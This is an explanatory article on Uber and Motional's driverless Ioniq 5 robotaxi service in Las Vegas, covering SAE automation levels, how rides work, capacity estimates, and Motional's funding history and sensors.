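# Uber and Motional's driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas

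## The three companies and the levels of driving automation

On 2 December 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber began matching riders in Las Vegas with robotaxis that had no human supervisor on board. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software drives. These were electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s with a driving system made by Motional. They had operated in the city since March with a person behind the wheel who could take over.

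Press reports attribute the service to different companies. Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, attributes it to Hyundai, and Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, to Uber and Motional. Neither is wrong, because all three companies are involved.

Motional builds the driving system, which consists of sensors, computers and software. The company is based in Boston and, according to its *Press Kit*, began in 2020 as a joint venture between Hyundai Motor Group and the parts supplier Aptiv. It also looks after the cars in service. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes a fleet team that inspects the vehicles before each shift, a central system that dispatches them, and trained agents who help them remotely.

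Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, owns most of Motional and makes the car, the Ioniq 5. Motional's equipment goes into the car on the production line. In the finished car, Motional's software sends commands to brake or turn, and Hyundai's platform operates the brakes or steering in response.

Uber supplies the riders and the app. *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026) reports that a customer who orders one of several ordinary Uber ride types may get a Motional car instead of a human driver, at the usual fare. The customer can refuse the match. Motional and Uber set out these terms in a joint announcement in March (Motional, 2026), and they work under a ten-year framework agreement signed in 2022. According to the announcement, Motional's cars meet Uber's safety guidelines for such vehicles, but Uber plays no part in the driving.

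### Who watches the road, and who handles a failure

Motional calls its driving system "Level 4". The number comes from J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE wrote the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's own version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now due for revision.

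J3016 divides up the dynamic driving task, SAE's term for everything a driver does in real time to operate a car in traffic. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and spotting and reacting to objects. It excludes choosing the destination and timing of the trip, so Uber's matching of riders with cars does not affect the level of automation.

Driving automation has six levels, from 0 to 5. Each level describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control for the motorway and a Level 4 parking feature. The level depends mostly on who watches the road and who handles a failure.

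| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Driving system | A human who must respond when alerted | Set conditions |
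| 4 | High driving automation | Driving system | Driving system | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Driving system | Driving system | Wherever a typical human driver could manage |

The answers to both questions are the same for Levels 0, 1 and 2. These levels differ in whether the system controls steering and speed. It controls neither at Level 0, one of them at Level 1, and both at Level 2.

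At Level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed at the same time, within set conditions. It may recognise some objects and events but not all. The driver has to handle the rest, supervise the system the whole time, and take over at once when necessary, such as when a camera fails.

A Level 4 system performs the entire dynamic driving task within set conditions. It also performs what SAE calls the fallback, which is the response to a failure or to the car leaving those conditions. No human is expected to intervene, so a person in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is on. In one of SAE's examples, a car drives itself along a freeway while its owner, who should take the wheel at the end, has fallen asleep. A Level 4 system still brings the car to a safe stop, whereas a Level 3 system would have alerted the owner and relied on the owner to respond.

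The set conditions are called the operational design domain, which is the combination of places, hours, roads and weather in which the makers of a driving system intend it to work. Motional describes its domain by road type, speed, daylight or darkness, and weather, among other constraints. A level means little unless one also knows the domain. SAE points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. SAE therefore treats the numbers as names for different divisions of labour and does not rank them.

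When a Level 4 car cannot or should not continue its trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Typically the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help, but stopping in its current lane can also qualify if the failure or the road allows nothing better. A catastrophic fault, such as losing the main power supply and then the backup, can disable the driving system itself and prevent it from reaching this condition. The vehicle may then have a separate way to stop in place, but SAE's levels do not cover this last resort.

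Manufacturers assign a level to a driving automation system based on its design. SAE acknowledges that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level. "Level 4" on a Motional car is therefore Motional's statement of what the system is designed to do and what it leaves to people, not a certification or safety rating. The level must still match the design. For example, SAE classifies a system that relies on a remote human to perform the fallback, even occasionally, as Level 3.

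### Why "Level 2++" is missing from the standard

These categories are difficult for carmakers who sell to private owners, because J3016 classifies features as Level 2 even when buyers can see a large difference between them. A feature that holds a car in its lane on the motorway and keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 2. So is a feature that takes the car across town through junctions and roundabouts, provided the owner has to watch.

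The industry has added labels with plus signs, such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. Partridge (2026) uses the second label in *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality*, a comment on a trade show for automated vehicles. No official body has defined the difference between the two labels. "Level 2++" usually means driver assistance that covers most of a trip while the human must keep supervising. Hyundai plans this kind of system for its personal cars.

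SAE rules out such labels in principle. Its levels are never fractional, and a qualified level would obscure which jobs belong to the human, which the scheme exists to make clear. The phrase about mimicking Level 3 creates this confusion. Level 3 begins where the human may stop watching, regardless of how well the system drives. A system that drives without error for an hour has not reached Level 3 if its owner must keep watching.

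J3016 can already convey what the plus signs advertise by stating the level and the operational design domain together. In those terms, Level 2++ is Level 2 with a wide domain. The label may well help sell cars, since buyers pay for the wide domain. But it also suggests that the car is close to Level 3 or 4, even though the owner has exactly the same duties as any other Level 2 driver.

### Three cars

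Between March and December 2026, each Ioniq 5 in the Las Vegas service carried a safety operator, a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over. Motional calls this person a "vehicle operator". The operator had the ordinary steering wheel and pedals, a button on the wheel to disengage the system, and a red emergency stop. On a given day, the operator might have touched none of these controls.

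A driverless car runs with no human supervisor inside. That car had one, so it was not driverless, even though the supervisor had little to do that day. SAE defines a person's role by what the design and instructions require, regardless of what the person actually does, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver.

The car was Level 4 by design, even though its operator was doing a Level 2 driver's job. Under SAE's rules, a level follows the design that the maker intends for production, so a test driver who supervises a Level 4 system does not turn it into a Level 2 system. The same rule applies to vehicles in commercial use, such as Motional's cars once they were past testing and carrying Uber customers. Motional's March announcement is consistent with this, describing the car as "Level 4-capable" and an operator as "monitoring the road ahead". TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up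 in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reports that the people in Motional's earlier cars could take control at any moment. The car remained at Level 4 when the supervision ended on 2 December.

The second car has nobody at the wheel. It stops at roadworks that are not on its map. A person in an office looks at the scene through the car's cameras and suggests a path around the cones, and the driving system steers and brakes along it. Guidance from a person elsewhere who does not steer or brake the car is called remote assistance. The car is driverless, and it is operating at Level 4 as well as designed for it. SAE added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" in 2021. In an interview for SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair counted this among the more important changes in the new edition.

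An empty driver's seat is poor evidence of a car's level of automation, because small changes to the remote helper's job would change the level. If the helper steered the car past the cones from the office, that would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. If the helper waited on call to take over whenever the system failed, the car would be Level 3. Even a Level 2 car can have nobody inside, as when the driver stands on the pavement, holding down a button on the key while the car parks itself and letting go if a dog runs into its path.

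Motional places its remote agents in the first group, since they can suggest a course of action but never take control of the vehicle. If a car meets something outside its operational design domain, an agent can also trigger the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. This is compatible with Level 4, because SAE allows a human to request a stop as long as the driving system carries it out. The design would not be Level 4 if the system needed the agents to notice that it had left its domain, since a Level 4 system has to monitor and enforce its own limits. Motional does monitor its driverless cars remotely for this purpose, but it describes remote assistance as support and expressly not as a failsafe. By the company's own description, then, the design is Level 4.

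The third car is privately owned and drives from door to door, but its owner must watch the road all the way. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz plans an early-access programme for a similar system, its point-to-point driver assistance MB.Drive Assist Pro, in selected Californian cities from December 2026. A car that its owner must supervise throughout is Level 2, not driverless, however long the trip and however rarely the owner has to step in. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

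From the pavement, Motional's car and the privately owned car would look the same, each with a person in the driver's seat, hands idle and eyes on the road. Motional's operator was there only for a stage of development, in a car designed to run without one. The privately owned car relies on its owner's attention even as a finished product, and nothing else is guaranteed to catch a mistake if that attention lapses.

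## The service that opened on 2 December 2026

Every ride starts as an ordinary request in the Uber app, and Uber's software picks the car. Motional has no passenger app of its own, as TechSpot points out, so riders cannot book its cars directly. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, told *The New York Times* that the company wants to "make our rides available to people in an ordinary way".

### From request to drop-off

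Riders who request UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric can be matched with a Motional car. UberX is the standard private ride. The Comfort options cost more and provide newer, roomier cars, and the electric options provide battery-powered ones. Motional's Ioniq 5 qualifies for all four.

A visitor who requests an UberX from a casino on the Strip at 3 p.m. may be matched with a human driver or with a robotaxi that has nobody in the driver's seat. If the match is a robotaxi, the app always tells the visitor before the car arrives, and the visitor can accept it or switch to a car with a human driver.

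Riders can improve their odds of getting a robotaxi by switching on "Autonomous vehicles" in the app, under "Account", "Settings", then "Ride Preferences". This does not reserve a robotaxi, and one that arrives may not be Motional's. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox also began offering rides through Uber in November, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026).

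This way of assigning cars suits a very small fleet because Uber sends a human driver when every robotaxi is busy. Most riders never learn that a robotaxi was possible. A company with its own app and the same few cars would have to keep customers waiting or turn them away.

After the visitor accepts, the car appears on the live map. An Uber help page written when the cars still carried safety operators, *Autonomous Uber rides with Motional in Las Vegas, NV*, describes the next steps. The rider checks the licence plate and model against the details in the app, then taps "Unlock car". Uber allows seven minutes for boarding. The car takes up to four passengers, three in the back and one in the front passenger seat. Uber allows service animals but not pets, because later passengers may have allergies. It may have revised some of these rules for the driverless service.

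When a rider opens the door, the car gives a spoken welcome and a reminder about seat belts. The rider then starts the trip from the Uber app or a touchscreen in the car. The screen and the voice are available in English, Spanish, French and Korean, according to Dnistran. Riders can also use the touchscreen to set the temperature and the fan, and iHeartRadio provides ad-free music.

During the trip, the main screen shows a map of the route and what the sensors detect, including traffic signals, other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and construction cones. Passengers can check whether the car has detected a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but the display shows less about what the car will do next.

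Passengers can reach a customer support agent through the Uber app or the in-car screen for problems such as a seat belt that will not fasten. This support is separate from the remote assistance that Motional's agents give to the driving system. Some events will need both, such as when a car stops in an awkward place and the passenger wants to know why.

At the destination, riders collect their belongings and get out, as they would from any other Uber, but there is no driver to tell them if they have left a phone on the seat.

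### Fares, hours and places

A robotaxi ride costs the usual Uber fare, with no surcharge or discount, which makes it easy for riders to accept. Uber and Motional have therefore not passed on any saving from removing the safety operator, though with so few cars there may not be a saving yet.

The cars take riders from noon to 10 p.m., seven days a week. In early December the sun sets in Las Vegas at about 4:30 p.m., so the cars operate for more hours in darkness than in daylight. Their operational design domain therefore includes city streets at night. Someone who leaves a show at 10:30 p.m. will go back to the hotel with a human driver because the robotaxi service has ended for the day.

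These hours also weaken one of the business reasons for choosing Las Vegas. TechSpot observes that visitors fill the city's streets at all hours, and that a robotaxi working nearly 24 hours a day recovers the cost of its sensors, computers and maps faster than one that often stands idle. Motional's cars are open to Uber riders for ten hours a day. Dnistran reports that Motional plans to add hours but gives no date.

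The service area covers casino pick-up zones on the Strip, entertainment and dining venues Downtown, and some shopping and community districts. On the Strip, the cars pick up and drop off passengers at designated points, according to *현대차그룹 모셔널, 라스베이거스서 우버로 '완전 무인' 로보택시 영업 개시* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report that cites Hyundai Motor Group.

Motional was more specific in its March announcement, naming the ride-hailing zones at two Strip hotels, Resorts World and Encore at the Wynn, and at the nearby Westgate resort. It also listed kerbside stops Downtown and throughout Town Square, a shopping district south of the Strip. All are on or close to Las Vegas Boulevard, which runs along the Strip and north to Downtown, so cars can travel between them without using a highway.

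Town Square is near the airport, but the airport is not on Motional's list, and neither company has announced airport or highway trips. This is a large omission for a service aimed at visitors, many of whom take their first and last rides in the city to and from the airport. They will still take those rides with human drivers.

The places that Motional does serve are difficult for a different reason. *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) describes a hotel's ride-hailing zone as tight and busy. The car has to manoeuvre among people, luggage, vans, shuttles and vehicle doors that may open at any moment. Other companies' robotaxis use the same zones. Low speeds limit the harm a mistake can do, but a car that hesitates can block everyone behind it. A safety operator could have ended such a hold-up by taking the wheel, but nobody on board a driverless car can do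 that.

### What changed after March

For riders, the supervised service that opened on 13 March 2026 was almost the same. It used the same car and offered the same four ride types at no extra charge. Riders got the same notice of a match and the same option to switch. They could opt in under Ride Preferences, unlocked the car from the app and heard a similar welcome.

The main difference from the earlier supervised service was that no one sat behind the wheel. Major wrote in March that Motional would gather feedback from Uber customers during the supervised phase to make the robotaxi comfortable and seamless before switching to "rider-only" service later in the year. A Motional official told The Korea Times, in *Hyundai Motor's Motional launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026), that the company would use this feedback to prepare to go driverless by the end of 2026. The driverless service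 opened on 2 December, four weeks before that deadline.

Feedback of this kind can help improve a pick-up point or a confusing instruction on a screen, but it is much less useful for judging whether the car is safe without its operator. A passenger can tell whether the car braked smoothly, but not what it would have done without the operator. Motional needed other evidence to decide whether to remove the operator, such as its records of test driving, which Nam puts at more than a million miles.

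In March, a rider who missed the spoken instructions could ask the operator in front. The cars have had no operator since December, so riders have to rely on the screen, the voice and the support line. This makes the touchscreen more important, particularly for a visitor who speaks little English or whose phone battery runs out during the trip.

The service area may have grown since March, when Motional and Uber said they planned to expand it. Dnistran's description of the December service includes "community districts", which the March list did not, and The Las Vegas Focal, citing Uber, has the cars operating throughout the Resort Corridor, the area around the Strip. Both descriptions suggest a wider area, but neither names a new stop, and "community districts" could be a looser term for places the cars already served. The March announcement gave no operating hours, so it doesn't show whether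 the noon-to-10 p.m. window is a new restriction.

Press accounts also differ on what was new in December. The Las Vegas Focal calls the launch Motional's first commercial *driverless* service, which fits the company's history. TechSpot makes the broader claim that it is the first commercial autonomous ride service either Hyundai or Motional has operated, but Motional's March announcement claimed extensive experience of commercial robotaxi operations and more than 130,000 rides in earlier pilot programmes.

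Nam describes a pilot with safety operators that had been running since 2022. It did start that year, but it was later interrupted. Major wrote in March that she was proud to have the robotaxis available to the public "again", and The Las Vegas Focal says the companies relaunched the pilot that month.

### A handful of cars

Motional opened the driverless service with what Dnistran calls "a handful" of vehicles and intends to add more gradually through the end of the year. Without an exact count, any estimate of the service's capacity requires assumptions.

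Assume that ten cars are available, which is probably generous. Assume also that each works the full ten hours and completes two trips an hour. The daily total is then:

10 cars × 10 hours × 2 trips an hour = 200 trips a day.

Two trips an hour allows 30 minutes for each, including the drive to the rider, boarding and the ride. A passenger who uses the full seven-minute boarding allowance takes almost a quarter of that time. The estimate also includes no time for charging, cleaning or waiting for the next request. If these took two hours of each car's shift, the total would fall to 160 trips. With five cars and no such interruptions, it would be 100.

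A human driver working the same shift at the same pace would also complete 20 trips, so on these assumptions the launch added about as much capacity to Uber's Las Vegas business as ten more drivers would have. If we also assume that riders made 10,000 eligible requests in the area during those hours, Uber could send a Motional car to one in 50 of them. Opting in would improve a rider's chances of getting one, but would not increase the number of cars.

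The income is also small. At 200 trips a day and an assumed average fare of $15, the service would bring in $3,000 a day to cover the cars, the remote agents, the fleet staff and Uber's share. The opening fleet cannot be profitable at that size, but it lets the companies run the whole operation without an employee in the car and find out what goes wrong.

At 200 trips a day, the cars would have completed about 800 trips by the close of service on 5 December, the fourth day. At that rate, Motional would need 650 days, until September 2028, to match the 130,000 rides of its earlier pilots.

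Eight hundred trips can reveal an obvious fault, such as riders being unable to start the car, but they provide almost no evidence about rare events. If a serious incident happened on average once in 10,000 trips, the chance of seeing none in the first 800 would be 0.9999^800, or about 92 per cent. An opening week without a serious incident would therefore be likely at that rate, and also if the service were ten times safer.

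In their early coverage, Dnistran, Nam and TechSpot report no incident, but they rely on statements and interviews, and none of them describes taking a ride. They are good sources for how the companies intend the service to work. Riders' own accounts are needed to establish how long people wait for a car, how often they refuse one and how close to the door it drops them.

The service opened with a handful of cars, but a spokesperson told Dnistran that Motional wants hundreds of robotaxis running in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, four weeks after the opening. That target includes cars for testing and development as well as cars for Uber riders, so it isn't a forecast for the Uber service alone. Pittsburgh is a research and development site, with no clear date for driverless cars on its streets.

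Motional could therefore reach its target with only a modest number of cars open to the public. If it had 200 robotaxis at the end of the year, split evenly between the two cities, and used half of the Las Vegas cars for testing, 50 would be left for Uber. At the same pace and over the same hours, those 50 cars could provide 1,000 trips a day, which is five times the assumed opening supply and equal to what 50 human drivers could provide in the same shift.

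## Motional's first attempt in Las Vegas, 2018 to 2024

In 2022, Motional told Uber and Lyft customers to expect driverless rides in Las Vegas in 2023. By May 2024, it had not put a driverless car on either network, one of its two owners had stopped funding it, and it had stopped carrying passengers.

### Lyft rides with a driver on board

Aptiv, the parts supplier that later co-founded Motional, started offering self-driving rides in Las Vegas in January 2018 at CES, the city's annual technology fair. It worked with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Aptiv (2018) counted more than 400 rides in that trial. On 3 May it opened the service to the public with 30 cars, and riders had to opt in. De Vos (2018), in *Aptiv Celebrates 5,000 Self-Driving Public Rides*, reported a total of 5,000 rides by late August, with two employees in each car, a "safety driver" and a "safety operator".

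The cars were BMW 5 Series saloons. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Autonomous vehicles to be tested in Las Vegas next year*, the safety driver was there for emergencies and drove the car on private property. Casino driveways are private property, so a human probably drove the first and last stretches of a trip between two resorts. Motional's cars now have to handle those crowded pick-up zones with nobody at the wheel.

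Motional counts more than 130,000 rides from its early pilots. Most took place before November 2020, when the company already claimed "well over 100,000", which leaves fewer than about 30,000 for the next three and a half years. If the pandemic stopped the service in March 2020, the BMWs had averaged about 150 rides a day until then. From November 2020 to May 2024 the average was closer to two dozen a day. Part of the drop may be due to the pandemic, since Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that Lyft rides had resumed only in late October 2020. Even so, a company building toward a mass service would normally give more rides each year.

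All of these rides had a safety operator on board, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). They gave Motional practice in picking people up, routing cars and dealing with complaints, but they are weak evidence of how the cars would have performed without an operator.

### A joint venture worth $4 billion

Aptiv and Hyundai agreed in 2019 to form an equally owned joint venture, which Aptiv valued at $4 billion. Aptiv contributed its driving technology, patents and other intellectual property, and about 700 employees. Three Hyundai companies, Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, together contributed $1.6 billion in cash and $0.4 billion in vehicle engineering services. The partners completed the deal on 26 March 2020, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2020), and later named the company Motional.

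Hyundai supplied nearly all of Motional's initial cash, and Motional has depended on Hyundai's cash ever since. Some later accounts, including one by the Korean business news service KED Global, report that each partner put in $2 billion. This is misleading because $2 billion was the value assigned to each partner's contribution, not the amount of cash each put in.

The partners initially planned to test fully driverless systems in 2020 and to have a driving platform ready for robotaxi companies in 2022.

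### An empty driver's seat and a steward beside it

In October 2020, Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Motional's plan to test cars without a safety driver. Motional's *Earning our Driverless License* (2020) announced the approval on 17 November and promised driverless cars on public roads "in the coming months". The test cars would carry no members of the public and would run separately from the Lyft service.

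Motional kept to that schedule. In February 2021 several of its cars drove on public roads in Las Vegas with nobody in the driver's seat. They handled junctions, pedestrians, cyclists and unprotected turns, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Motional (2021) called itself one of the first companies in the world to go driverless, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD endorsed the tests after an 18-month review.

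A person whom Motional called a safety steward still watched the road from the passenger seat of each Chrysler Pacifica minivan. Laura Major, then Motional's chief technology officer, had said beforehand in Transport Topics' *Hyundai-Aptiv Venture Wins Driverless Test Approval in Nevada* that this person would stop the vehicle if anything went wrong. With a supervisor on board, the cars were not yet driverless in the way that the December 2026 ones are.

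The tests were still an advance on the Lyft rides because the steward could only stop the car, leaving the rest of the driving to the system. A safety driver can also nudge the wheel or ease off the accelerator, and these small corrections can hide a system's weaknesses. Motional reported that no steward had needed to intervene, but it did not give the number of miles its cars had covered this way, so it is hard to tell how significant that record is.

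### The promise of 2023

In the same February 2021 announcement, Motional said it would launch a driverless service with Lyft in several cities in 2023. It was still giving that date in August 2022, when it put the Ioniq 5 on Lyft in Las Vegas with a safety operator. Karl Iagnemma, then its chief executive, said the launch showed that the company was "on track to deliver a fully driverless service next year" (Motional, 2022). Passengers could unlock the doors from the app and start the ride from a screen in the car, using controls that Motional had built for driverless cars and was testing early.

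On 7 December 2022, Motional's cars became available to Uber customers in Las Vegas, again with safety operators. Motional was already delivering meals for Uber Eats in greater Los Angeles. The ride service worked much as the 2026 one does, but covered only UberX and Uber Comfort Electric. Motional aimed to start driverless rides for the public in 2023, first in Las Vegas and later in Los Angeles (Motional, 2022).

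In January 2023, Hyundai Motor (2023) narrowed this to late that year in publicity for the car. In June, *IONIQ 5 set for fully driverless public taxi service* (Bin and Kim, 2023) quoted Iagnemma as saying, "This is the year when Motional's IONIQ 5 robotaxi goes fully driverless."

Motional gave some driverless rides in 2023, but only to riders it had selected beforehand. Ordinary Uber and Lyft customers could not get one. Motional did not open the public service that year and moved the planned launch to 2024.

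Within about three months, Motional delivered the tests it had described in 2020, but the public service took more than five years from the February 2021 announcement. A company running a test can choose the cars and roads and keep a steward on board, while a public service has to accept anyone who requests a ride in the area, many times a day, at a cost that fares might one day cover.

### Why Aptiv stopped paying

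Aptiv's chief executive, Kevin Clark, told investors in January 2024 that the company would put no more capital into Motional and would try to reduce its stake. According to IoT World Today's *Hyundai Self-Driving Taxi Company Takes Hit as Key Backer Pulls Out*, Clark praised Motional's progress but thought a return on the investment was a long way off. The cost of the technology, mainly the hardware, made it hard to sell to ride-hailing companies.

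Clark was also open about Motional's effect on Aptiv's results. A company that owns half of another must usually report half of its losses, even in a year when it invests nothing in it. Aptiv expected this "equity loss" from Motional to reach about $340 million in 2024, or $1.20 per Aptiv share. Tiwary reported for Reuters that Aptiv forecast a total profit of $5.55 to $6.05 per share, so Motional was costing Aptiv's shareholders roughly a sixth of their potential earnings.

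If $340 million was Aptiv's half, Motional was on course to lose about $680 million that year. Aptiv's annual report for 2025 supports a figure of that size. Its significant affiliates, including Motional, had a combined net loss of $624 million in 2023. The report does not give Motional's loss separately, but Aptiv received dividends from its affiliates, so some of them were presumably profitable and Motional's own loss may have been larger than the combined figure.

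Motional was also short of cash. Just Auto cited reports of a $750 million shortfall, which the company had asked its shareholders to cover in the first half of 2024. Only one shareholder was still willing to put in money.

### What Hyundai bought for $923 million

In April 2024 Hyundai agreed to rescue Motional, and it completed the deal in May. It paid Motional $475 million for new shares and Aptiv $448 million for shares Aptiv already owned. None of the money paid to Aptiv was available to run robotaxis. Press accounts usually round the total to $1 billion.

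Kirkland & Ellis (2024), a law firm that worked on the transaction, gave the resulting split as approximately 85 per cent for Hyundai and 15 per cent for Aptiv. Those percentages refer to common equity, the ordinary shares, and the steps that led to them are easier to follow as shares of the whole company:

| Step in May 2024 | Hyundai, common | Aptiv, common | Aptiv, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
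| Before the deal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyundai pays Motional $475 million for new shares | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Hyundai pays Aptiv $448 million for 11% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Aptiv exchanges 21% for preferred shares | 67% | 12% | 21% |

Aptiv still held about a third of Motional's shares, counting both common and preferred. The usual figure of about 15 per cent counts only common shares, which made up 67 + 12 = 79 per cent of the company. Aptiv's part of that was 12 ÷ 79.

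The sale of 11 per cent for $448 million valued Motional at about $4.1 billion, almost the same as in 2019. The buyer and the seller had agreed that four years of work and spending had added practically nothing to the company's value, but that it was still worth billions at a time when its other owner would not invest any more.

Aptiv booked a gain of about $641 million on the deal for 2024, and it no longer had to report half of Motional's losses. Its equity losses from all affiliates fell from $110 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $27 million in the same months of 2025, according to Aptiv (2025). Much of this improvement came from the change in ownership, since Motional was still losing money but Hyundai now bore most of the loss.

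### Layoffs and a halt

At Motional's old rate of spending, Hyundai's $475 million would have lasted a little over eight months, so the company had to shrink or ask for more money. This estimate is based on a loss of $680 million a year, or about $57 million a month. Losses and cash spending are not identical, but they should be close for a company with so little income.

Motional had more than 1,300 employees before a 5 per cent cut in March 2024, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Motional Delays Commercial Robotaxi Plans Amid Restructuring*. In May it laid off about 550 people, some 40 per cent of its staff, in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, California and Massachusetts. That left around 700, about as many as Aptiv had contributed when the joint venture began.

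Transport Topics' *Motional Halts Las Vegas Commercial Self-Driving Operations* reported that 129 of the lost jobs were in southern Nevada. Motional stopped its Santa Monica meal deliveries and its rides with Uber and Lyft. It postponed its driverless launch to 2026 and began rebuilding its driving system around machine learning. According to The Next Web, the cuts were a condition of Hyundai's funding. Motional presented them as its own change of strategy, and both explanations may be true.

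### Competing explanations

The companies attributed the failure to high costs and technology that was not ready. Clark blamed expensive hardware, and Motional said it would resume commercial work "once the unit economics are more favorable", meaning once a ride cost less in relation to its fare. Iagnemma said in May 2024 that large-scale driverless service would "not happen overnight" and had to wait for the technology to evolve, according to Reuters.

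These reasons are closely connected. As long as the driving system needs a safety operator, the company has to pay for a human at the wheel as well as the sensors and computers meant to replace that human. It therefore loses money on almost every trip, which would also explain why Motional gave so few rides after 2020.

Observers outside the companies put more weight on other causes. KED Global blamed "regulatory and safety hurdles", and Reuters used nearly the same words about carmakers in general, which were cutting back on costly self-driving projects at the time. Regulation is not a very convincing explanation for Las Vegas, because Nevada had allowed Motional to test without a safety driver since 2020 and KED Global does not name a rule that stood in the way. It may still have played some part, since a paid service needs a further permit. The safety explanation is hard to separate from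 Iagnemma's, because a driving system that still has to evolve before it can work alone is not yet safe enough to do so.

The S&P Global analysts Carlson and Hazarika took Aptiv's withdrawal as a sign of wider doubt about whether robotaxis would ever repay the investment. Their view agrees with Clark's account, but they were responding to Clark's remarks and had no separate evidence about Motional.

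Motional missed its 2023 date before Aptiv withdrew, so the withdrawal cannot have caused the miss, although a shortage of money may already have been slowing the work. Aptiv's decision is a much better explanation for the longer delay from 2024 to 2026. Most likely, the technology was late, the delay made clear how much waiting would cost, and Aptiv, the partner less committed to making cars, decided to stop funding Motional.

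Nobody involved has published the evidence needed to determine why the service failed, such as how often safety operators took over in 2023 or what each ride cost. The companies also had an interest in how they explained the failure, because it is easier for a robotaxi company to blame "unit economics" than to admit that its car cannot yet drive unsupervised.

### Who pays now

The December 2026 launch showed that Motional had survived the restructuring and could remove the safety operator from a public service. It also met the date Motional had set in 2024, the first time the company had met its target date for driverless rides open to everyone. Motional has not yet shown that it can cover its own costs.

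Hyundai invested about $440 million more on 30 May 2025. Aptiv again invested nothing, and its share of the common equity fell to about 13 per cent. The Next Web reports instead that Aptiv led a $550 million funding round in August 2025 that valued Motional at $6.5 billion. Aptiv's annual report is the better source, since it is audited and Aptiv would have had to account for such an investment. It describes only Hyundai's May investment.

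With that payment, Hyundai had put about $2.5 billion in cash into Motional since 2020, in addition to the $448 million it paid to Aptiv. At the end of 2025, Aptiv valued its remaining shares in Motional at more than $1.1 billion, most of that in preferred shares, and it would have to write off much of that value if Motional failed.

Hyundai's payments to Motional in May 2024 and May 2025 were thirteen months apart. If Motional spent the first payment of $475 million in that time, it used about $37 million a month. At that rate, the second payment of $440 million would have run out around June 2026. This is a crude estimate, and Motional may have had other cash or spent less. If not, Hyundai has already paid again or will soon have to.

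Fares will not cover the shortfall for a long time. Hyundai's 2025 payment, spread over a year, comes to $1.2 million a day, which is 400 times the $3,000 a day that an opening fleet of ten cars might earn. At the same rate, fifty cars would bring in $15,000 a day before Uber's share.

Motional's future therefore depends on Hyundai's willingness to keep funding it, and Hyundai has had a bad year. Lee (2026), in *Motional's CES self-driving demo crucial to reviving market confidence*, reported in late November that Hyundai Motor's operating profit for the first nine months had fallen 17.7 per cent from a year earlier and that its shares had lost about 68 per cent of their value since a peak in June. Lee attributed the weak results to poor sales in Europe and Korea, the rising cost of investment in the United States and competition from Chinese carmakers.

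Lee also wrote that Hyundai had yet to deploy autonomous driving commercially in any market, evidently not counting the supervised rides in Las Vegas. The driverless launch a week later resolved that complaint, but it did less to satisfy the investors Lee described, who want Motional to cut its operating costs and become a viable business. They can next judge Motional at CES in January 2027, where it is due to demonstrate its technology, nine years after Aptiv gave the first 400 rides at the same fair.

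## How the Ioniq 5 robotaxi drives and handles failures

When Motional restructured in 2024, it kept the Ioniq 5 and rebuilt the software that drives it. A learned planner now makes most ordinary driving decisions. When something breaks, the car also relies on duplicate hardware and on simpler checks that run alongside the planner.

### Built in Singapore with 29 sensors

Hyundai builds the robotaxi on a dedicated assembly line at its innovation centre in Singapore and installs the sensors there, according to Motional's *Safety Drives Us*. Motional calls the vehicle one of the world's first autonomous vehicles certified under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. TechRadar considers the production line the main difference between this car and many competitors' cars.

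Fitting the sensors at the factory lets Hyundai mount and calibrate them the same way on every car. This matters because the software combines their measurements into one picture. If a camera pointed one degree to the side of its calibrated direction, the software would misplace a pedestrian 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres. It could then locate someone in the road who was actually on the pavement, or the reverse.

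Korea JoongAng Daily's *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch* gives a count of the sensors from January 2026:

| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13 | Light | Recognising objects, signs and signal colours |
| Radar | 11 | Reflected radio waves | Position and speed of moving objects |
| Short-range lidar | 4 | Reflected laser pulses | Distance to objects close to the car |
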